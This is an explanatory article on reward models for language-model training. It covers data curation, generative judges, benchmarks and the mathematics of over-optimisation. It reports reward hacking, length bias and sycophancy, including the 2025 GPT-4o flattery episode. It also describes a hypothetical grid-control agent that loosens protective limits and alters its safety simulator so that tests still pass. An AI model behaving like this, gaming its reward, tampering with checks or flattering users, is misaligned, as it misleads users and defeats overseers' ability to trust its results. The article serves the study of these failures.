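Liu, Zeng and their co-authors gathered 40 million preference pairs from public collections, many of them labelled by models. More of this data did not help by itself. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs failed to improve on their starting reward model, so they built a procedure that spreads a limited amount of human checking over the whole set:

1. Annotators verify a small, varied set of pairs, using the tools described above.
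2. The researchers train a reward model and test it on the verified pairs.
3. For each verified pair, they retrieve up to eight similar unchecked ones, taking more where the reward model was wrong or unsure.
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs. The prompt for each pair includes similar pairs that people have already judged.
5. The researchers retrain the reward model and repeat the process, eight times in all.

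This stage covered about a million pairs. No one checked the remaining tens of millions by hand. A pair needed no new label if the reward model agreed with its existing one, and language models judged the rest. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check.

The procedure kept 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a preliminary run, 290,000 of the curated pairs were enough to beat the earlier record. When the researchers reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6, which implies that many of those labels were originally the wrong way round.

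Human checking produced most of the improvement. In a test on the first round, filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1, which may be noise. Human filtering raised it by 2.3, and showing the language models similar human-judged pairs added another 0.9.

### Models that reason before scoring

A reward model that outputs only a number computes its score in one pass through the network, whereas a generative reward model writes an assessment first. DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model from 2025, writes principles for judging the question, critiques each answer against them, and then gives the scores. Developers can run it several times and combine the results, using a second model to discard the poorer assessments.

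NVIDIA trains its generative reward models on human judgements. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes one built on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. It reads two answers, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for coming close to the human scores and ranking, and training shows it every pair in both orders so that it doesn't learn to favour whichever answer comes first. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds written principles, so that developers can steer judgements about safety or how the model describes itself.

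All this writing makes each judgement take more compute. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes comparing every pair of answers that the policy generates for a question. For 16 answers, that would be 120 written comparisons, while an ordinary reward model would produce only 16 scores.

On 2025 benchmarks, better data mattered more than written reasoning. On RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0, or 70.3 with its second model, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which writes no reasoning, scored 86.4. But reasoning helps when a judge can work out the answer. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 89.8% on reasoning and 100% on coding at its highest effort setting, compared with 75.5% and 78.6% for the Skywork model. On knowledge questions, the Skywork model scored higher, with 76.6% against 67.5% for o3-mini.

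*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for long answers. Most single-number models reached only about 70% on mathematical reasoning, and generative ones did better. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), single-number models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative ones improved much more as size increased from 7 to 32 billion. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two designs. One model writes criteria and an assessment, and a second uses them, along with the answers, to produce the numbers.

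### Rubrics and scores for single steps

A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular question. For Ana's home-office claim, it might require an answer to use the rate of 6 crowns, leave out the half days, apply the limit of 210 days, and arrive at 1,260 crowns. An answer that omits the limit and arrives at 1,380 meets two of the four criteria. A plain reward model might give it a high score for being clear and confident.

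Rubrics also let one human comparison provide more training signal. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) turns the single preference label for each training question into a checklist, stores it, and uses it to score every answer the policy drafts to that question.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a pipeline that specifies the reward separately for each question. In a small blind test, human annotators, by majority vote, preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting model in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. When four language models judged by majority vote, the corresponding figures were 63.3% and 13.3%. The human annotators were not experts, so the test is better evidence of general appeal than of correctness.

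For long calculations, a reward model can score each step instead of the whole answer. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023. People labelled about 800,000 steps right, wrong or neutral, across 75,000 solutions to maths problems, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. The team then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Choosing the solution with the best step scores gave the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% using a reward model that scored only whole solutions and 69.6% using the most common answer.

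Marking each step of a solution shows where it went wrong, but takes people far more work than judging the solution as a whole. Math-Shepherd, a method from late 2023, avoids that work by having a model complete the solution many times from each step and counting how often it reaches the known answer. If few attempts from a step succeed, that step is probably a mistake. The method only works for problems with known answers.

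### AI feedback

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, showed that synthetic comparisons could replace human verdicts about harm. A model chose between two answers using a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful one, and its choice became the label. The reward model trained on about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 comparisons about helpfulness. People still wrote the principles and made all the helpfulness comparisons.

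*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also replaced human verdicts on helpfulness with those of the company's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of answers four times. The team averaged the judgements and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. A separate safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last stage of training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it kept them out of the earlier reasoning training, which used fixed checks, to prevent reward hacking.

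Banerjee and colleagues tested whether human or synthetic comparisons give more for the same money. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, counting only wages, and a synthetic one costs 1 to 2 cents, including writing both answers. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 synthetic comparisons of helpfulness. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind and had another model compare the trained models' answers with reference answers.

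Most of the gains from synthetic comparisons came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then levelled off. Models trained on human comparisons from HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA collection, hardly improved until the budget reached $13,000, when two of the three beat their best results with synthetic comparisons. In summarisation, human comparisons never matched synthetic ones. The Llama model reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons and up to 72% with synthetic ones. Splitting the $13,000 between the two kinds gave win rates of 52% to 56%.

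These results compare whole datasets, including the answers as well as the verdicts on them. Before DPO, each model was trained to imitate the preferred answers, which in the synthetic sets came from Tulu 3, a partly post-trained model. Some of the advantage is therefore distillation. The final judge was also a language model, but it agreed with the two human annotators 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (60% to 80%).

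Different starting models probably explain why AI feedback worked for Banerjee's team, while labels from language models alone added almost nothing in the Skywork experiment. Banerjee's team started with models that had little or no training as assistants, and almost any competent judge can identify what they should improve. The Skywork team started with a good reward model. The mistakes it still made were probably ones that other language models also make, and correcting them took people with search engines. AI feedback can thus replace most routine verdicts, but people still have to choose the questions, write the principles and settle the cases that models get wrong. The judge model has usually learned from earlier human preferences as well.

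### Whether benchmarks predict a better policy

Malik and colleagues built *RewardBench 2* to test reward models on harder and less familiar material than its widely used predecessor. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. For most prompts, a reward model has to score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five of the benchmark's six parts cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the right answers should score about the same.

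Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model led in mid-2025 with 84.1% overall, but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as writing without the letter "u".

A reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* predicts quite well how useful the model is for best-of-N, which means drawing several answers and keeping the one the reward model rates highest. Malik's team had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the models' *RewardBench 2* scores and the quality of their choices was 0.87.

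The benchmark score predicts the result of reinforcement learning much less well. The team trained the same policy, an early version of Tulu 3, with 17 reward models. The policy initially scored 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 brought it to a similar level, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieves with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had been built on a different version of Llama from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

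*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse training results. Narrower tests can be better predictors. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes pairs of answers in which the worse one has the more attractive style, and reward models that did well on these pairs tended to produce policies that relied less on length and formatting.

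Accuracy is an incomplete measure partly because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but separates their scores by only 0.001 would be perfect for best-of-N, yet it would barely change a policy trained under a KL penalty. Malik and colleagues cite work by Noam Razin's team showing that the spread of the scores also affects how well a policy learns. Benchmarks and best-of-N also use a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers.

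Raychev and colleagues saw the effect of this in their story-writing experiments. They trained policies with judges that either gave a verdict at once or reasoned first, then rated the policies with the 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the judges that answered at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

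With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the peak Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores in different units, were 961 and 803. With that gap, the better policy's stories win about 71% of comparisons. By the end of training, the policy with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had received no special training. Stopping the judge's training early, when it was less accurate, could also produce a better policy. Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already bigger than the policy.

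The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The model that rated the policies judges without reasoning, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the judges that don't reason. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of the human-written pairs, but that doesn't show how well its ratings match readers' opinions of the policies' stories. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

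## How hard can a reward model be optimised before it misleads?

Optimising against a reward model usually improves a policy's answers at first and makes them worse later, because searching for high scores also finds answers that the reward model overrates. A larger reward model or more human comparisons can postpone the decline. But according to the best current theory, the achievable improvement grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, roughly as the square root of its logarithm.

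### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

Suppose the tax developer's model writes 16 drafts of an answer, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the draft's true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 2.50 on average. Half of that is error, so the draft's true quality averages only 1.25.

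| Drafts | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In general, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{score}] = \text{score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

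when both averages are zero. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the winning score would reflect quality. Best-of-16 would then produce a score of 3.95 and a quality of 0.79.

A reward model's score can exaggerate how much answers have improved, but quality falls only if the highest scores go to worse answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every answer doesn't change which answer scores highest.

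### When quality falls

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, each scored 60% on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature. For the tax model, that feature might be the number of statutes an answer cites.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
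| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On ordinary output this reward model looks sound. A and B make up 98% of the answers, and it ranks them correctly. Best-of-N with the same numbers gives:

| Drafts | Average score | Average true quality | Chance of choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 87% |

The reward model's score keeps rising as the number of drafts increases, but quality peaks at four drafts. With 19 or more, the developer would do better to take the first draft than the highest-scoring one.

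For questions with a definite answer, the outcome depends on how the scores of right and wrong drafts are spread. Suppose right drafts score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong drafts score 0 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.5, because some are obviously bad and others are very persuasive. The highest of *N* bell-curve draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations, so the best wrong draft eventually overtakes the best right one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate that this happens at

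$$\ln N^{*} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m_{\text{right}}-m_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{right}}}\right)^{2}$$

where *m* is the mean score of each kind of draft and *s* its standard deviation. In this example *N*\* is *e*², or about 7. If the wrong drafts had a standard deviation of 1.25, it would be *e*⁸, or about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide to where accuracy peaks, but it shows how sensitive the limit is to a few persuasive wrong answers.

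Reward models are usually tested on how often they prefer the better of two answers. This pairwise accuracy determines only whether picking from two drafts gives better results than generating one. With many drafts, the result also depends on the extreme scores. Yano and colleagues find that as the number of drafts grows, the accuracy of the selected draft can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on these two factors.

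### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. Gao and his co-authors discuss reward models using a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional Goodhart is the loss to random error, as in the example with 16 drafts.
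- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
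- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the reward model.

Regressional effects reduce the gain from each further step of optimisation but can't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to extremal effects. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial behaviour and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

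### Rare but enormous errors

A KL divergence penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers the reward model can judge. Whether it works depends on how quickly the reward model's errors become rarer as they get larger. Light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, become rarer at least exponentially fast. Heavy-tailed errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential, as large gains and losses on financial markets do.

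Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model has a 1/*t*³ chance of producing an answer that the reward model overrates by more than *t*. A policy that behaves like the starting model 99% of the time, and otherwise gives answers overrated by more than 1,000, raises its average score by about 10 or more with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.15. If it instead gives answers overrated by more than a million once in 100,000 times, the average score still rises by about 10 or more, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. The answers have not improved in either case. If the errors were normally distributed, giving answers overrated by more than 1,000 even 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 5,000.

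The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores were close to a bell curve. The researchers also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35. A more powerful search might still find worse cases.

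The same paper proves that weakening the KL penalty keeps improving the answers if light-tailed errors are also independent of quality. Policies still over-optimise in practice, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because errors depend on quality. For example, suppose quality follows a bell curve, but the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the mean. Even if those errors average to zero, most of the very high scores will go to middling answers that the reward model overrates.

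The tail of the distribution of true quality also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results in which optimisation stays useful if true quality has a heavier tail than the reward model's error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows relatively heavier.

Best-of-N is less exposed to extreme errors than policy training because it can only choose among drafts the starting model writes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies scores whose chance of exceeding *t* falls roughly as exp(−*t*^θ), which is a heavy tail when θ is below 1. The highest score among *N* drafts then grows no faster than (ln *N*)^(1/θ), up to a constant.

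### How far best-of-N moves a model

Best-of-N leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it changes the distribution of the answers that users see. To measure this change, rank all the answers the model might give by score, and let *u* be the share that score below the chosen answer. For a single draft, *u* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *N*, high values are more likely, with a density of *N u*^(*N*−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

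$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For 16 drafts, this comes to 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). For 1,000 drafts, it is 5.9 nats. Going from 16 to 1,000 drafts takes about 60 times as much generation and roughly triples the divergence.

This formula is an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although researchers long treated it as exact. If a model can answer only "Yes" or "It depends", each with a probability of one half, and the reward model scores "Yes" higher, best-of-16 returns "Yes" almost every time. Its divergence is 0.69 nats, and drawing more drafts cannot raise it above that.

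The formula is accurate for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word. Beirami and colleagues show that its error for best-of-*N* is at most 2*N*(*N* − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for best-of-16 is less than 0.0005.

### The 2022 curves

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge answers at every stage of training. Gao's team avoided this expense by using a reward model instead. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

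The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers fitted a curve for each method, with *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

*R* is the gain in gold score. The constant α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. Each method has its own α and β. The team chose the best-of-N curve using up to 1,000 drafts, then confirmed that it also predicted the result for 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is probably inaccurate very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

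The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | α/(2β) | *e*^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β*e*^(α/β − 1) |
| Divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

Under these formulas, best-of-N loses its gains very slowly. If quality peaked at 100 drafts per question, the whole improvement would disappear only at about five million. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from the policy produced by the previous one.

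The gold reward peaked higher with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, but β fell as the reward model grew. If α is three times β, reducing β by a fifth moves the peak to 4.5 times the divergence and makes the gold gain there 1.7 times as large.

The policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than the smaller one. It gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner.

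Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N for a similar change in gold score, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. A KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given divergence, so it acted much like stopping earlier. The team suspected that other training settings might change this.

The gold-model design does not capture failures in which people prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want, because a gold model trained on their choices learns the same preference. The gold and proxy models in this study also had the same architecture, so they may have shared weaknesses that the measurements could not reveal.

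### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it still over-optimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested it and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL penalty, and GPT-4 judged the policies' summaries against those in the dataset.

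As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further away, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, they often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the comparisons. The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The smallest policy's win rate fell almost at once, while the largest policy's showed little or no decline under IPO.

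These methods still learn an implicit reward. The accuracy with which that reward ranked pairs of answers barely predicted the quality of the policy's summaries. A correction for length, which discourages the policy from simply writing more, did not prevent over-optimisation.

### What more comparisons add

In the 2022 experiments, larger sets of comparisons gave better results, but there was no simple rule for how much better. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Four passes over a small set of comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over a set four times as large improved it substantially.

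In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a rule. They model the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developer has *M* comparisons and allows the policy a divergence of at most *K* from the starting model. Any given answer has a probability *p* of being a suitable response to a new question. The average gain in quality then satisfies

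$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two separate upper bounds on the gain. Each has the form *a*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, where *t* can be any positive number, and is smallest at *t* = √(2*a*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*a*).

The limit from *K* starts with a policy that has learned nothing from the comparisons. It chooses without regard to quality, so its average gain is zero, and the gain from a single answer varies like a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when the distribution moves by a divergence of *K*:

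$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The best choice of *t* turns this into σ√(2*K*).

For the limit from *M*, note that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and on average at most 2*pM* of these suit the new question. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. The policy can't do better than choose the best of the suitable answers that someone has compared. The expected maximum of that many bell-curve draws gives

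$$\text{gain} \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and so σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)). The smaller of the two limits applies, and no cleverer way of training the reward model can get round it within this model. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close. The developer takes about √(2*M*) answers, compares every pair, and uses the resulting ranking. When *K* and *p*√*M* are large, this gets within a factor of about √2 of the limit, even if the comparisons are noisy.

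The assumption that one answer's quality gives no information about another's is unrealistic, because reward models are useful only when they generalise. The constant *p* accounts for this only crudely, by letting comparisons made for one question apply to others. Support for the rule therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

### Testing the rule

The team followed the 2022 design with newer models. The gold model was NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions people had asked chatbots, and the gold model compared the answers in 300 pairs per question. The team trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest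 average gain in gold score that best-of-N reached at any number of drafts.

Those peaks closely followed a straight line when plotted against √(ln *M*). The line explained 97% to 99% of the variation for all three proxy sizes when the labels had no noise, and 95% to 96% when about a third of the verdicts were reversed. The results were almost the same when the team replaced best-of-N with a reweighting of the 8,192 answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. The rule held even though the gold scores did not follow exact bell curves.

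The data clearly rule out faster growth. For the smallest proxy without label noise, a line in √*M* explained 80% of the variation and a line in *M* only 57%. A line in √(ln *M*) explained 99.2%, but a line in ln *M* explained 99.0% and fitted that proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence for √(ln *M*) is stronger for the two larger proxies, but each fit uses only ten models. The smallest set of comparisons also covered only two questions, so some of the improvement with larger sets may come from a greater variety of questions.

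For a developer with few judgements, the slow growth is discouraging. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies their number by 500, but the square-root term rises only from 2.53 to 3.55:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 300{,}000}{\ln 600}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.6}{6.4}} \approx 1.4$$

At $1 to $10 per human judgement, the cost would rise from $600–$6,000 to $300,000–$3 million. If plain ln *M* were the right rule, the term would roughly double instead. The return is also better when few of the compared answers suit a new question. With *p* at 1%, the theoretical limit rises by a factor of 1.8, though from a lower starting point.

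The same theory suggests that the divergence budget should grow in line with ln(*pM*), so each doubling of the comparisons justifies only another 0.69 nats. In best-of-N, a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can choose among roughly twice as many drafts before the reward model becomes the limiting factor.

No one has yet tested the rule with human labels or full policy training, and the results may be less orderly in both cases. Raychev and colleagues did train policies in their story-writing experiments. Special training raised a reasoning judge's agreement with the gold model from 60.0% to 83.2% on a fixed set of pairs, yet the policy trained with this more accurate judge ended up below the one trained with the less accurate judge.

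### When over-optimisation could be catastrophic

Researchers call a proxy reward hackable if it ever ranks the worse of two policies above the better one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that knowing a reward is hackable is not enough to tell whether optimising it produces a harmful policy, let alone a catastrophic one. A decline in a tax chatbot's answer quality, for example, is a nuisance, and the developer can return to an earlier version of the model.

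In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study when maximising a fixed reward would be catastrophic. Their agent knows its environment well, and its reward depends only on outcomes. They compare it with an untrained agent that acts at random. An untrained robot falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something that no one wants. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between those two cases.

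One of their examples is an agent that runs an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both actions once they had thought of them, but a capable agent has too many other options for anyone to list in advance.

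The main theorem gives the least information that the proxy reward must contain about the designers' true preferences for a capable agent to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^{*};\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

*V*† is the safety threshold, and *v* is approximately the value of optimising an arbitrary goal. Bern(*x*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *x*. *p*_att is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the single most achievable outcome if it tried. It matters because many outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the reward must identify enough good ones that at least one is possible.

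With a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary goal worth 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If the agent could bring about any particular outcome only one time in a million, the reward would have to contain at least 4 million bits of information. The tax developer's 5,000 comparisons provide at most one bit each, so they would supply at most 1/800 of that.

Limiting the agent's capability can make even a poor proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any nonzero amount of information, some proxy reward improves on the untrained agent if optimisation is weak enough. The proof requires only that some of the best untrained policies sometimes turn out better than others. The result resembles the pattern in the curves for reward models, where moderate optimisation helps and strong optimisation harms.

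The weakest assumption is again that nothing about the value of one outcome can be inferred from the value of another. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but the information requirement stays just as large if the outcomes in each group are either all possible or all impossible. If the agent could reach at least one outcome in most groups, far less information would be enough. The theorems also assume that the designers finalise the reward before the agent learns about its environment. They do not cover a reward that people keep correcting while the agent works, or a trained model that is no longer explicitly maximising anything.

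## What has over-optimisation done in practice, and what reduces it?

Over-optimisation has made chatbots long-winded and flattering and, in one case, prone to mentioning goblins. Several remedies reduce it, but none eliminates it. Most make better use of the human judgements a developer already has, so they cannot correct a bias in those judgements.

### Longer answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually makes answers longer. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement in reward comes from length alone. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human comparisons of long answers, training increased a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. The average reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 when the researchers compared answers of similar length, so about 98% of the gain came from longer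 answers. Length accounted for 73% of the gain on a set of conversations and 47% on technical questions.

In another experiment, a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length replaced the reward model. A judge model preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the real reward model. Picking the longest of eight drafts from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, so training for length must also have changed the answers in other ways.

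Developers have since tried to remove reward models' preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. The oldest favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five scored confident wrong answers above wrong answers stated with doubt. When a correct answer began by expressing uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

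### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse users' beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree.

Suppose a taxpayer writes that the yearly limit for home-office claims is 215 days, when it is 210, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.05 higher than every correcting one. Raters with that score gap prefer the agreeing answer only 51% of the time, but with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(0.05/0.05), or 2.72:

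$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 2.72 \approx 1.17$$

Odds of 1.17 mean that the trained model agrees 54% of the time.

Real scores vary within each group of answers. If *p* is the starting model's rate of agreement, the change in that rate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}}+(1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

where each *m* is the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over the answers in that group and *r* is the score. The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make the policy more sycophantic even if corrections score better on average. If the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake, training changes little.

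Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

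The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them from the same kind of rater would not remove the bias. Raters may favour answers that agree with a misconception because agreement seems supportive, or because they hold the misconception themselves. The paper therefore conjectures that sycophancy is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer.

### The GPT-4o update

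OpenAI added a reward of that kind in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's default instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

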